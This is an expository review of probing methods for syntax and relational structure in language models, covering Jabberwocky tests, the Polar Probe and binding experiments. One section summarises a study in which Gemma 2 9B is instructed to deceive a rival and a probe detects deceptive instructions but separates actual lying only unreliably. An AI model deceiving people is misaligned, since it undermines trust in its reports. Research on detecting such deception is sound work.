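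A structural probe could succeed partly by using associations between words, such as dogs being likely to chase things. To test this, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, trained probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on sentences like those in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", which kept English grammar but had pseudowords in place of many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

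A pseudoword looks like an English word but has no meaning. The researchers started from a database of one-syllable pseudowords, added regular English endings, and substituted them only for words of the same grammatical form. "The dogs chase a cat" might become "The glomps spreeve a thrund". Word order and words like "the" and "of" stayed the same, so each sentence kept its original dependency tree. A probe that had learned only grammar should have done equally well on both versions.

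They tested the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 with two probes. They scored the structural probe by how well its predicted distances ranked the pairs of words, with 1 as a perfect score. The second, which they called the perceptron probe, uses the same distance formula but is trained directly to recover the correct tree. They scored it by the percentage of links it found.

Baselines matter here because simple rules can recover much of a syntax tree. The Path baseline links each word to the next, and the Majority baseline uses the most common links for sentences of the same length. Neither uses the words themselves, so nonsense words cannot affect them. Other baselines are probes trained on vectors that identify each word and its position but contain no context.

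Every combination of probe and model did worse when tested with nonsense words. With the perceptron probe, scores fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across the three models. All three still beat the baselines, and BERT remained 20.4 points ahead of static word vectors combined with position information.

With the structural probe, BERT's lead over Majority fell from 0.078 to 0.037, a reduction of 53%, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017, a reduction of 77%. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 that comes from linking each word to the next. The two probes' results for the same models are strikingly different, even though the probes share a formula and differ mainly in how they are trained and scored.

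### Did the probe rely on meaning, or did the nonsense confuse the model?

The drop in performance shows that these probes do not detect grammar independently of the words, but its cause is less clear. The probe may have relied on word meanings, which the pseudowords removed, or the language model may have failed to build its usual representation, leaving less for the probe to detect. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell draw no conclusion about how much grammar the models encode. They say a fair test of the models would also train the probes on nonsense, but they did not have enough pseudowords to do this.

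Strange input may not be the whole explanation. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested structural and Polar Probes on sentences whose words were more or less predictable to the language model. Unpredictable words had little effect on accuracy. If surprise alone disrupted the representation of grammar, accuracy should have dropped noticeably.

But an unexpected English word is a much milder change than a pseudoword. The English word appeared in many other sentences during training, and its vocabulary embedding reflects this. A pseudoword may be split into several unfamiliar pieces. When this happened, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used only the activation of the first piece. That may have put GPT-2 at a particular disadvantage. It processes text from left to right, so if "glomps" is split before the final "s", the first activation cannot contain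 the plural ending. BERT and RoBERTa can pass information from the ending back to the first piece. The researchers don't test this explanation, but it could account for some of GPT-2's poor result.

Changing one word at a time would help separate the possibilities. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes sentences in which exactly one noun, verb or adjective is replaced with a pseudoword. The researchers built them to compare language models with each other, but they could also be used to test probes. If the pseudoword disrupted only its own links, the probe would probably be missing that word's meaning. If it disrupted links between ordinary words elsewhere in the sentence, the problem would more likely lie in the model.

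High scores on nonsense sentences are not necessarily evidence of grammar either. These sentences keep their word order, so a probe can still rely on linked words tending to be close together. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues found that probes had a strong bias towards linking nearby words. A distance of three words between a subject and its verb reduced accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the Polar Probe tended to link the verb to "cat" as well as "mouse". The probes still did far better than a baseline that used only distance, so proximity explains only part of their success.

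### Probe accuracy and grammatical performance

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models with higher probe scores make fewer grammatical errors, as might be expected if probes measure how well a model represents grammar. The study covered 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. It measured grammatical performance with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in a small grammatical detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model succeeds on a pair if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability.

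They trained three kinds of syntax probe on each model, including the structural probe. To reduce the influence of individual words, they first subtracted each word's vocabulary embedding from its activation. They then applied the probes to the correct BLiMP sentences and checked whether probe accuracy predicted the models' benchmark scores.

Across the whole BLiMP benchmark, the structural probe accounted for about 5% of the variation in performance between models, after adjustment for sample size, and this was not statistically significant (p = 0.117). A probe that identified the word each word depends on had no measurable relationship with performance. Of the 13 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, only anaphor agreement, the rule that makes "herself" match "Amelia", gave a significant result, and only for two of the probes.

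Even that result may be a coincidence. Agarwal and colleagues trained another probe to recover the distances between static GloVe vectors, a task designed to have nothing to do with grammar. The probe's accuracy still significantly predicted how well models handled irregular word forms. A probe's accuracy can therefore correlate with a grammatical skill even when the probe doesn't measure grammar.

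A comparison of only 32 models could easily miss a modest relationship, especially as their overall performance varied little. The researchers therefore also tested, within each model, whether the structural probe recovered more of the tree in sentences from pairs that the model got right. It recovered significantly more for at least five models in only 8 of BLiMP's 67 test sets.

They also examined four difficult test sets in which a particular link should matter, such as the one between a subject and its verb. They compared the probe's success in finding the link with the model's success in choosing the right sentence from a pair. In three of the four sets, for most models, both succeeded or both failed only 40 to 60% of the time. A match rate near 50% is not conclusive, because it can arise when the probe nearly always succeeds and the model succeeds half the time. But it gives no sign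 that the models needed the link the probe was reading. The models may represent the link in a form that a linear probe misses, or choose the right sentence without using it.

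## The Polar Probe: reading a relational graph from distances and directions

The structural probe's distances are the same for "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs". To tell such sentences apart, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, read the direction from one word to another as well as the distance between them. Their "Polar Probe" is named after polar coordinates, which locate a point by a distance and an angle.

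On ordinary English sentences, these directions separated the types of grammatical link with an AUC of 0.95. The structural probe reached 0.74, and a Polar Probe trained on a language model with random weights reached 0.50, which is chance. But the trained models' raw activations reached 0.80 without any probe, probably because words with the same part of speech have similar activations. A subject link joins a noun to a verb, so the difference between their activations points in roughly the same direction in every sentence.

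The 2026 version replaces grammar with relations that a text has just introduced, such as which object is left of which. This removes most of the help a probe could get from word type, because the entities in each graph are all of one kind. The words "ball" and "plane", for example, don't indicate which object is on the left. Family trees are an exception, since names also indicate gender.

### From activations to a graph

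Like the structural probe, the Polar Probe subtracts one activation from another, here those of two entities, and multiplies the difference by a learned matrix B:

δᵢⱼ = B(hᵢ − hⱼ)

In Llama 3 8B, an activation has 4,096 numbers, and by default B reduces these to 512. The length of the result should show how close the two entities are in the relational graph:

distance(i, j) = ‖δᵢⱼ‖

For the type of relation, the probe also learns a prototype vector pᵣ for each type r, and measures how well δᵢⱼ lines up with it:

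cosine(i, j, r) = (δᵢⱼ · pᵣ) / (‖δᵢⱼ‖ ‖pᵣ‖)

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Swapping the entities reverses δᵢⱼ, so one prototype can represent both "right of" and "left of".

For example, suppose the description is "The ball is left of the plane. The ball is below the shirt." Suppose also that B places the ball at (0, 0), the plane at (1, 0) and the shirt at (0, 1), and the prototypes are (1, 0) for "right of" and (0, 1) for "above".

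| Pair | Difference | Distance | Cosine with "right of" | Cosine with "above" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plane − ball | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| shirt − ball | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| plane − shirt | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

The two stated relations have the shortest distances, and the cosines show that the plane is to the right of the ball and the shirt is above the ball. The plane is also below and to the right of the shirt, but the greater distance between them indicates that they are not neighbours.

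The word-pair classifiers of the 2010s also took differences between vectors, and they failed because each word made a fixed contribution to the score. The Polar Probe has a similar limitation, since the sign of its cosine depends only on which entity has the larger coordinate along the prototype. But its coordinates come from activations, which change with the text. If "ball" and "plane" had fixed coordinates, the probe would place the ball on the same side of the plane in every layout and be right about half the time. To do better, it needs activations that encode where the ball is in the particular description.

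### The two losses

Training adjusts B and the prototypes together. The first loss concerns distance:

structural loss = 1 − Spearman correlation(probe distances, graph distances)

The graph distance between two entities is the number of links on the shortest path between them. Spearman correlation compares the order of two lists. It is 1 if they have the same order, 0 if there is no relationship and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The probe therefore has to rank near pairs before far ones, but a distance of two links need not be exactly twice a distance of one. Ranks change in jumps, so the probe can't be trained on them by small adjustments, and the researchers used a smooth approximation instead.

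The second loss concerns direction, and covers only pairs that have a relation:

angular loss = average of (cosine − target)²

The target is 1 for the correct relation type, −1 if the relation runs the other way and 0 for every other type. The total loss is the structural loss plus five times the angular loss. The researchers chose this weighting after trying several.

In the layout above, both losses are zero. If B had placed the shirt at (0.6, 0.8), the shirt would still be 1 from the ball but only 0.89 from the plane. The shirt and the plane, which are unrelated, would be the closest pair, so the exact Spearman correlation would be −1 and the structural loss 2. The shirt's cosine with "above" would be 0.8 instead of 1, and its cosine with "right of" would be 0.6 instead of 0. The angular loss, averaged over two related pairs and two types, would be 0.1, and the total loss would be 2.5.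 Training would push the shirt back towards the vertical, which reduces both losses.

### Five domains

Diego-Simón and colleagues tested the method on five kinds of structure and grouped them by whether their graphs fit a flat (Euclidean) space.

| Domain | Entities | Relations | Flat space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of variables | letters | greater than, less than | Yes |
| Spatial layout | ball, plane, shirt | left, right, above, below | Yes |
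| Social interaction | farmer, pilot, teacher | follows, helps, and the reverse of each | Yes |
| Family tree | James, Joseph, Amelia | mother, father, daughter, son, sister, brother | No |
| Metro map | lake, mall, hospital | one stop before or after on a given line | No |

A program generated the flat graphs on a grid. It started with one occupied point and repeatedly filled a free point next to an occupied one until there were enough points. It then assigned the entity names at random and recorded a relation between each pair of neighbours. Variables lie along a single line. For social interactions, "follows" and "helps" replace the horizontal and vertical directions. Real helping and following need not form a grid, but the researchers used only cases that do.

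Family trees do not fit because steps in a flat space lead to the same point in any order. A "mother" step followed by a "father" step ends at the same point as the reverse, but in a family the first route leads to the mother's father and the second to the father's mother. Siblings are also a problem because if Anna is Grace's sister, then Grace is Anna's sister, so a "sister" direction would have to be its own opposite. The researchers gave sibling relations no prototype and used them only in the structural loss.

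In a metro map, distance is the number of stops on the shortest route. Suppose two lines cross at the mall, and each line has a stop on either side of it. These four stops are each one stop from the mall and two from each other. In a flat space, two points that are 1 from the mall can be 2 apart only if they are on exactly opposite sides of it, and four points cannot all be opposite one another. Strictly speaking, the same is true of a spatial layout with an object surrounded by four others, so the division is less clear for metro maps than for family trees. A flat arrangement can still be approximately right for both metro maps and spatial layouts, especially within a small neighbourhood.

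### Descriptions that hide the structure from simple cues

Each domain had the same amount of data as the family trees: 30 training graphs, 50 test graphs with 30 descriptions each, and one pool of 13 names for both. With B at its default size, the probe fits about two million weights to those 30 graphs, so it could easily memorise the training data. Memorised layouts would help little on the test graphs, at least in the grid domains, because the names are in new positions.

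Each text starts with a domain prompt, followed by every relation in the graph in random order. Each relation appears in one of two equivalent forms, such as "James is the dad of Joseph" or "Joseph is the son of James". Without this variation, word order could reveal the graph. For example, if descriptions always went from left to right, a probe could place the objects correctly using only the order in which they were mentioned.

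This is a real danger, because language models do track order. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) tested Llama 2 7B on texts that listed seven objects and the boxes that held them. It found a direction in the model's activations along which the boxes lined up by order of mention. Moving the first box's activation along that direction made the model answer with the second object, then the third, and so on. The direction still tracked order when added filler words changed the boxes' positions in the text.

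Related names can still appear close together after shuffling, so the probe reads the names in the closing question instead. A question such as "Who are James, Joseph, and Amelia?" can prompt the language model to gather what the text said about each person. A high score therefore shows that the structure is available at that point, but the model may not have assembled it while reading the description. The domain prompt also encourages the model to assemble the structure. For spatial layouts, it specifies that the objects lie on a square grid and instructs the model to infer their coordinates.

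### Scores on familiar names

The probe worked best on the middle layers of Llama 3 8B. Around layers 12 to 15, the Spearman correlation was about 0.80 for whether a relation existed and 0.50 to 0.70 for its type. With random weights, both correlations were close to zero at every layer. Type scores were lowest for metro maps, where they peaked in later layers, and were fairly high for family trees even in early layers.

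The name "existence" is slightly misleading. The score compares the order of all the distances in a graph, so a score of 0.80 does not mean that the probe found 80% of the relations.

The type score is harder to interpret, because even a perfect arrangement would score below 1. Diego-Simón and colleagues define it as the correlation between the cosines for all pairs and their targets, which are zero for unrelated pairs. In the three-object example, the plane and the shirt have cosines of 0.71 and −0.71 where the targets are 0, which lowers the correlation to 0.86. For variables on a perfect line, every pair has a cosine of 1 or −1, but only neighbours have a nonzero target. The correlation for n variables is then √(2/n), which is 0.82 for three variables and 0.63 for five. Type scores of 0.50 to 0.70 may therefore be closer to a perfect layout's score than they appear.

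This also complicates the results for graph size. Both scores fell as the researchers added entities, which they attribute to the rapidly growing number of possible graphs. The type score would fall somewhat even with perfect geometry. But going from three to five variables on a line lowers the best possible type score by only about a quarter, whereas type scores for social interactions and metro maps fell by more than half when the graphs gained two entities. The probe, the language model or both must have done worse on the larger graphs.

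Other comparisons suggest that the structure depends on what the language model has learned:

- In the Pythia family, scores rose with model size, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, although the probe's output stayed at 128 dimensions. With random weights, models of every size stayed near chance.
- In OLMo 7B, whose developers published checkpoints from its training, scores rose gradually over nine checkpoints and were still rising at the last.
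- Reducing the probe's output to about 32 dimensions preserved most of its performance. For the order of variables, two dimensions were enough for the best type score.

The last result makes memorisation less likely, since a smaller probe can store separate answers for fewer pairs of names. But at 32 dimensions, B still has about 131,000 weights.

The researchers also removed B and trained only the prototypes, to measure how much of the geometry is present in the raw activations. Existence scores were close to chance. Type scores were high for spatial layouts and family trees but near chance for the other three domains. Some of the high score for family trees could come from the names themselves. In spatial layouts, the program assigned the names at random, so they can't explain the score. The model's activations therefore seem to encode left–right and up–down directions that can be detected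 without a trained map.

### Does the language model use this geometry?

A probe can read information that the language model does not use. To look for a connection with the model's behaviour, Diego-Simón and colleagues gave 500 graphs to Llama 3 8B and asked about one relation in each, such as which variable is immediately greater than y. They recorded the logit of the correct answer, the model's raw score before conversion to a probability. This logit tended to be lower when the probe made larger errors in relation types, but showed no such pattern with errors in the probe's distances.

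The result for type is what we would expect if the model relied on the directions the probe reads. But it could also have a common cause, since a relation stated in a confusing place might be difficult for both the probe and the model, even if the model answers by some other route. The missing correlation for distance is a reason for caution about that half of the method. The existence score is higher than the type score, but nothing in this test connects it to the model's answers.

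Changing the activations is a more direct test. The researchers converted a prototype back into a vector in the model's activation space using the pseudo-inverse of B, the closest available thing to an inverse of the map. They then added a multiple of this vector to the activation of the correct entity, or subtracted it. In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, adding it made the correct answer more likely and subtracting it made that answer less likely.

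Opposite effects from vectors of the same length are good evidence that the direction matters, because damage to the activation alone should lower the probability of the correct entity in both cases. But the experiment measured only that probability. The added vector might have made the entity more likely as an answer in general, without changing its place in the graph. A stronger test would move the ball to the other side of the plane and check whether the model's answers to several questions changed accordingly. A random vector of the same length would also have been a useful comparison.

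### Experiments that change who goes with what

Studies of binding provide stronger evidence of this sort. Binding means keeping track of which attribute belongs to which entity, for instance when a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that a language model adds matching tags to the activations for each entity and its attribute. "Alice" and "France" would get one tag, and "Bob" and "Thailand" another. When asked about Bob, the model would retrieve the country with Bob's tag.

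If tags are simply added, subtracting one and adding the other should reassign the pair. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the tags by averaging over 500 examples, and used it to swap the tags of the two countries, the two people or both. The table shows how often LLaMA 30B then gave the answer matching the original text. For comparison, they repeated the swaps with random vectors of the same length.

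| Tags swapped | First person | Second person | First person, random vectors | Second person, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Either swap reversed the model's answers, and making both restored them. General damage or a more attractive answer is unlikely to explain that pattern. The tags also worked across tasks. In the capitals task with three pairs, where chance is 0.33, the researchers replaced the tags with ones estimated from other tasks. Accuracy was 0.71 with tags from a task about coloured shapes and 0.80 with tags from one about fruits, compared with 0.88 for the task's own tags and 0.31 for random vectors. A code that works for both people and shapes cannot consist of memorised names. However, Feng and Steinhardt also found a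 question-answering task that the model solved in a different way, so this is not the only method that models use.

These tags show which things go together but not how they are related. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied texts with several relations per entity, such as where each person was born and where they live now. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, the activation of an attribute encoded two numbers, one for the order in which the text introduced the entity and one for the order in which it introduced the relation. If Jose is the second person and current residence the second relation, the activation for Jose's current city encodes (2, 2). Plotted in two dimensions, the attributes formed a rough grid.

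The researchers tested this with questions of the form "Sean is to Perm as Jose is to what?", which never name the relation. Shifting the relation number in the activation for "Perm" lowered the model's score for the original answer and raised its score for Jose's attribute under the next relation. Disturbing the activations along the grid's directions reduced accuracy, but doing so along random directions had little effect.

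The grid is linear and low-dimensional, like the Polar Probe's geometry. But the grid position of "Berlin" is in the activation of "Berlin" itself, whereas the Polar Probe finds a relation by comparing two entities. The binding experiments therefore support the general idea that models build reusable codes for relations, but they don't confirm the Polar Probe's particular geometry.

It is also unclear how widely any one code is shared across domains. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the directions for different domains barely overlapped, except for spatial layouts and the order of variables. Dai and colleagues (2026) found that a grid learned in one domain did not reliably fit another, but the fit improved when they shifted the activations by the average difference between the domains.

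Codes based on order also become less reliable as texts get longer. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models with lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". When Gemma 2 2B read lists of 20 groups with three entities each, a group's position largely determined the model's answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of its behaviour in the middle. There, the model relied more on finding the answer through another word in its group and on following a pointer to the answer itself. Something similar may contribute to the Polar Probe's lower scores on larger graphs, although nobody has tested this.

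A language model may also fail to develop a reusable code if a shortcut is enough for its training data. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small models to complete patterns of the form ABA or ABB. To test whether a model represented the roles A and B separately from the tokens filling them, they swapped the average activations for the two roles and checked whether the answer changed to fit the other pattern. It did in 98% of cases when any token could fill either role in training. When each token filled only one role in training, the rate was close to zero, even though accuracy on familiar material was nearly perfect. With a small vocabulary, these models failed when the tokens' roles were reversed. In this case the model itself used the shortcut, so even a perfect probe would have found no general code.

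## The Polar Probe with new names, new wording and no prompt

The main results for the Polar Probe come from new graphs described with familiar names and relation wordings, so the probe may have memorised relations such as "plane left of ball", as Diego-Simón and colleagues feared.

A lexical shortcut would more plausibly be a separate code for each name than a stored answer for each relation. The probe could learn one direction that shows where the plane is, another for the ball, and so on, since each name would appear in about seven of the 30 training graphs. It would then handle new layouts of familiar objects but fail when a dog or a table appeared. If it stored each relation separately, it would have no answer for most relations in new graphs. The 13 names in the spatial layouts form 78 pairs, and each pair has four possible arrangements because either object can be left of the other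 or above it, which makes 312 combinations. The 30 training graphs have three objects each and contain only 60 relations.

The researchers tested the probe by replacing the names, rewording the relations and removing the domain prompt. For each domain, they had set aside 13 new names and a second set of wordings. The table gives examples.

| Domain | Training names | New names | Training wordings | New wordings |
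|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial layout | ball, bus, coin | dog, chair, cup | to the left of, on top of | leftward of, over |
| Family tree | James, Amelia, Grace | Daniel, Emily, Lucy | mom of, son of | mother of, offspring of |
| Metro map | lake, mall, airport | river, bridge, library | one stop before | one stop back from |
| Order of variables | d, f, z | w, b, x | less than | fewer than |
| Social interaction | farmer, pilot, teacher | baker, nurse, lawyer | follows, helps | pursues, assists |

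### What each change can show

The test with new names keeps the same wordings, prompt and kinds of graph. A score near zero would mean that the probe works only for the 13 names it trained on. A high score would be evidence against stored pairs and against a separate code for each name. The probe could still be using cues that the old and new names share, such as gender in the family trees.

With new wordings, the names stay the same. The probe reads only the names in the closing question, so a relation's wording can affect it only through what the language model has carried over from the description. If "leftward of" affects the names' representations in the same way as "to the left of", the probe is not relying on traces of particular words. A low score is harder to interpret, because the language model may have failed to understand the unusual wording. The changes are also fairly mild,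 since "leftward" contains "left" and the metro descriptions keep "one stop".

Removing the domain prompt hardly tests memorisation, because the names and wordings stay the same and a probe that had memorised the 13 names could do just as well without the prompt. It tests whether the language model builds the structure without being prompted to. The prompt for spatial layouts requests coordinates on a grid and lists the objects and relations, and all of this is removed at once. A high score would show that the model needs none of it, at least while the closing question about the entities remains. A low score would not show which part mattered. It could, for example, result from losing the list of objects, since each name would then first appear in the middle of the description.

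### The order of the losses

At the probe's best layer in Llama 3 8B, removing the domain prompt reduced the scores modestly, and new wordings caused a further modest loss. New names caused a much larger loss. The scores stayed well above the random baseline in every condition. The researchers show the sizes of these losses only in a chart.

They conclude that the geometry "reliably generalizes to new structures". The results rule out memorised names as the whole explanation, since a probe that relied only on "ball" and "plane" would perform at chance with "dog" and "chair". But "reliably" seems too strong for new names, because so much of the performance depended on the familiar ones.

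Diego-Simón and colleagues also tested spatial layouts in more natural language. A language model wrote descriptions with varied relation wordings, and another version of the dataset covered Italian, Spanish, French and English. Probes trained on the original, formulaic descriptions scored substantially above both chance and the untrained-model baseline. This tests wording more broadly than replacing each phrase with a single substitute. The multilingual version may also test names, since an Italian description would presumably call the ball "palla". However, the probed model may represent "palla" and "ball" similarly in its middle layers. Success would then be evidence against memorised tokens, but the probe could still have a separate code for each kind of object.

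### Why new names might cost so much

A probe that has found a general geometry can still do badly on new names if it was never trained to ignore what makes them different, so the large loss suggests memorisation but doesn't establish it.

To read the graph, the probe's learned map B has to discard the information each activation carries about the name itself. The average activations of 13 names can differ along at most 12 of the 4,096 directions, so discarding those 12 can be enough in training, but new names may differ along other directions.

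For example, all 13 training objects are manufactured things, such as a ball, a bus and a coin, while the new ones include a cat, a dog and a tree. Suppose that B gives each object three coordinates, two for its place in the layout and one for whether it is alive. The third is 0 for every training object, so it cancels whenever the probe subtracts one object from another, and training gives the probe no reason to remove it. Now take a dog that is left of a chair and below a cup:

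- dog = (0, 0, 2)
- chair = (1, 0, 0)
- cup = (0, 1, 0)

The first two coordinates describe the layout perfectly. Yet the dog is 2.24 from both the chair and the cup, while the chair and the cup, which have no stated relation, are only 1.41 apart. The probe therefore ranks the wrong pair as closest. The direction from the dog to the chair also has a cosine of 0.45 with "right of", instead of 1.

This probe has trained on too few names rather than memorised any relations, so a larger pool should help. Some evidence for this comes from images. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), probes trained on some combinations of visual concepts and tested on others did better when the training combinations were more diverse, even with pretrained vision models. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) describes an earlier result in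 which models trained on simple commands could handle the held-out verb "jump" once their training data contained more verbs. That result is about training whole models, so it is only an analogy for a probe.

A larger pool would be easy to arrange for most domains, though not for the order of variables, where the two pools of 13 letters already use up the alphabet. For example, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues used 61 objects to study spatial relations in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model (*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, 2025).

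One could also try to correct for the new names without retraining the probe. Averaging the activations of "dog" over many random layouts should leave mostly what is specific to the word. Subtracting that average from each activation of "dog" should leave mostly its place in the layout. If the scores recovered, the probe's geometry was general and the word-specific part of the activations had lowered the scores. If they did not, a separate code for each name would become more likely.

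A similar correction helped Dai and colleagues transfer their grid of entities and relations between domains. The Polar Probe would need a different correction for each name, because it compares entities by subtraction, which cancels any shift they all share.

As further evidence that the probe doesn't rely on names, Diego-Simón and colleagues report that its relation directions barely overlap with the vocabulary embeddings. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because almost any two unrelated sets of directions would barely overlap in a 4,096-dimensional space. On their measure of overlap, which runs from 0 to 1, two random planes would score about 0.0005. By the middle layers, the model may also encode a word's identity along different directions from those in its vocabulary embedding.

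### How much a single new wording can prove

The modest loss with new wordings depends on which wordings the researchers chose. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how much that choice can matter. In one part of the study, Gemma 2 9B plays a game in which it knows a secret bit (0 or 1) and is told either to report it honestly or to deceive a rival. Jayabahu trained a probe to tell which kind of instruction the prompt contained.

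The two instructions were each written in five wordings. Jayabahu trained the probe on four wordings and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each had been left out once. Four of the wordings used contrasting words such as "truth" and "falsehood" or "disclose" and "withhold". In the other, the two instructions had no negative vocabulary and differed only in which answer they assigned to each value of the bit. The table shows the AUC on the unseen wording.

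| Layer (of 42) | Unseen wording has contrasting words | Unseen wording has none |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.969–1.000 | 0.404 |
| 16 | 0.825–1.000 | 0.501 |
| 24 | 1.000 | 0.991 |
| 32 | 0.998–1.000 | 0.974 |
| 42 | 0.942–1.000 | 0.867 |

Anyone who had tested layer 8 with only one of the first four wordings would have concluded that wording made no difference. The probe was probably relying on the contrasting words that all four share. Jayabahu predicted the same pattern for probes trained on a single wording, and at layer 8 this broadly held. Transfer among the four wordings gave an average AUC of 0.948, but transfer from them to the fifth gave 0.497.

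The Polar Probe could have a similar dependence that the new wordings don't reveal, since "leftward" and "left" share a cue. The natural-language descriptions make this somewhat less likely. But an average over many wordings can hide one that fails, so separate scores for each wording would be useful. The results for names, wordings and the prompt also come only from the layer where the probe did best, whereas the effect of wording in Gemma changed greatly with depth.

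Another of Jayabahu's experiments shows that a probe can fail badly when its training wording is too uniform. Each prompt gave the lengths of two queues and a rule, such as that the bit is 1 if queue P holds more items than queue Q. When every training prompt used "more than", the probe could learn just which queue was longer. At layers 16 and 20, it was perfect on prompts with the same rule, but its AUC fell to 0.000 on prompts with "fewer than", meaning it ranked every case the wrong way round. The Polar Probe's training data guards against this error because each relation can appear in either direction, as "left of" or "right of".

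A probe that works with every wording may still be detecting something other than what its users think. At layers 24 and 32, the Gemma probe reliably detected deceptive instructions in all five wordings. But the model did not always follow those instructions, and the probe was inconsistent at separating trials in which the model lied from those in which it did not. At the final layer, the AUC for this was 0.607 with one unseen wording and 0.080 with another.

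### When new words confuse the language model

Poor results with a new wording may have nothing to do with the probe. Pashby (2026), in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, asked four language models about family relations without a probe. Each of 500 family graphs had two descriptions, one in ordinary words and one with invented words that the prompt defined. In one ordinary description, for example, Julia and Ben are siblings and Ben is a parent of Eric. In the other version, "wug" is defined as the sibling relation and "nuk" as parenthood, and the same facts become wug(Julia, Ben) and nuk(Ben, Eric). Both versions include Julia's gender and the question of how she is related to Eric, and the answer is "aunt".

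Every model did better with ordinary words when it had to answer immediately. The table also shows accuracy when the models could first reason for up to 512 tokens.

| Model | Ordinary words | Invented words | Ordinary words, with reasoning | Invented words, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6% | 29.0% | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8% | 70.2% | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2% | 86.2% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
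| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4% | 93.0% | 96.8% | 95.4% |

Reasoning almost closed the gap, so the models could use the invented words, but they did so less reliably when they had to answer at once. The versions differ in more than vocabulary, because the definitions make the text longer and the facts can come in a different order. Qwen3.8-27B often gave answers outside the list of accepted terms, especially with invented words, though a gap of about 25 points remained among its valid answers. For Qwen3.8-Max, most of the gap came from questions about great-aunts and great-uncles. Without those questions, the gap was 1.4 points and not statistically significant.

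If the Polar Probe does worse with new wordings, the reason could be that the language model has not worked out the relations. Invented words such as "wug" would be a much harder test than "leftward of", because they share nothing with the training wordings and get their meaning only from the prompt. We therefore can't infer from a small loss with "leftward of" how the probe would do with them. Running the probe on paired graphs like Pashby's could also help explain the models' wrong answers. If the probe found the right graph in the activations when the answer was wrong, the model had probably understood the definitions and failed later, perhaps in combining the relations or choosing the English term.

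Pashby also found that listing terms in the prompt can make a large difference. In a harder version of the task, Gemma 4 31B's gap was 35.6 points when the model was simply asked for the relation, but 4.0 points when the prompt also listed the 15 possible answers. Adding the same list took Qwen3.8-27B from doing 11.6 points better with ordinary words to 9.8 points better with invented ones. The parallel with the Polar Probe is loose, because its domain prompt lists the relations in the description, not possible answers. But Pashby's result suggests that the list could matter separately from the instruction to infer coordinates, and that removing both at once may hide opposing effects.

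### A shortcut that survives all three changes

The random baseline in these tests is close to zero, so it is easy to beat if the text contains an easier cue. For the existence score, that cue is whether two entities appear in the same sentence. Each description states every relation in the graph and nothing else, so two entities have a relation exactly when some sentence mentions both.

A simple program could use this to link names that share a sentence and count the links between any two entities. It would get every distance right without using any relation words, whatever the names or wording, and with or without a prompt. The language model may do something similar when it processes the closing question, by adding to each name information about the names that appeared beside it. A probe could then score well on existence even if the model had not encoded what any of the relations meant.

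Reading the names in the closing question keeps the probe from using the distance between words, but the model can still carry over which names appeared together. Adding sentences such as "The ball and the cup are both red" would break the link between sharing a sentence and having a spatial relation. A fair comparison would also include the simple program's score.

The type score is less vulnerable to a lexical shortcut, because knowing that "ball" and "plane" share a sentence does not reveal which is on the left. In the spatial layouts, where the names are placed at random, beating chance on relation type with new names is good evidence of relational structure. It is much weaker evidence in the family trees, where the gender of a name can hint at the relation.

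A stronger approach is to use texts in which word associations suggest the wrong answer. Dai and colleagues did this with short texts about a nurse and a chief executive, each of which established who was male and who was female. They used the activation for "male" or "female" to predict which person the word described. Accuracy was 0.95 on texts that matched the stereotype and 0.94 on texts that contradicted it. A method that relied on word associations would have done much worse on the texts that contradicted the stereotype.

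### Separating the probe from the model

A fuller study would first test all eight combinations of old or new names, old or new wordings, and the prompt present or absent. Diego-Simón and colleagues describe the loss from new wordings as "additional", which could mean that they had already removed the prompt. Testing every combination would settle this and show whether the effects depend on each other. For example, the prompt might matter little for familiar names but a good deal for new ones, since it introduces them before the description begins. Removing the list of names, the list of relations and the instruction to infer coordinates one at a time would show which part of the prompt matters most.

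The names need more variation too. One could train probes on pools of different sizes, such as 13, 50 and 200 names, with the same number of graphs, and test them all on the same unseen names. If the loss shrank as the pool grew, the small pool was probably the cause. Swapping the two existing pools would be an easy way to check whether the second set of names is unusual. The new letters, for instance, include "a" and "i", which are easy to confuse with ordinary words.

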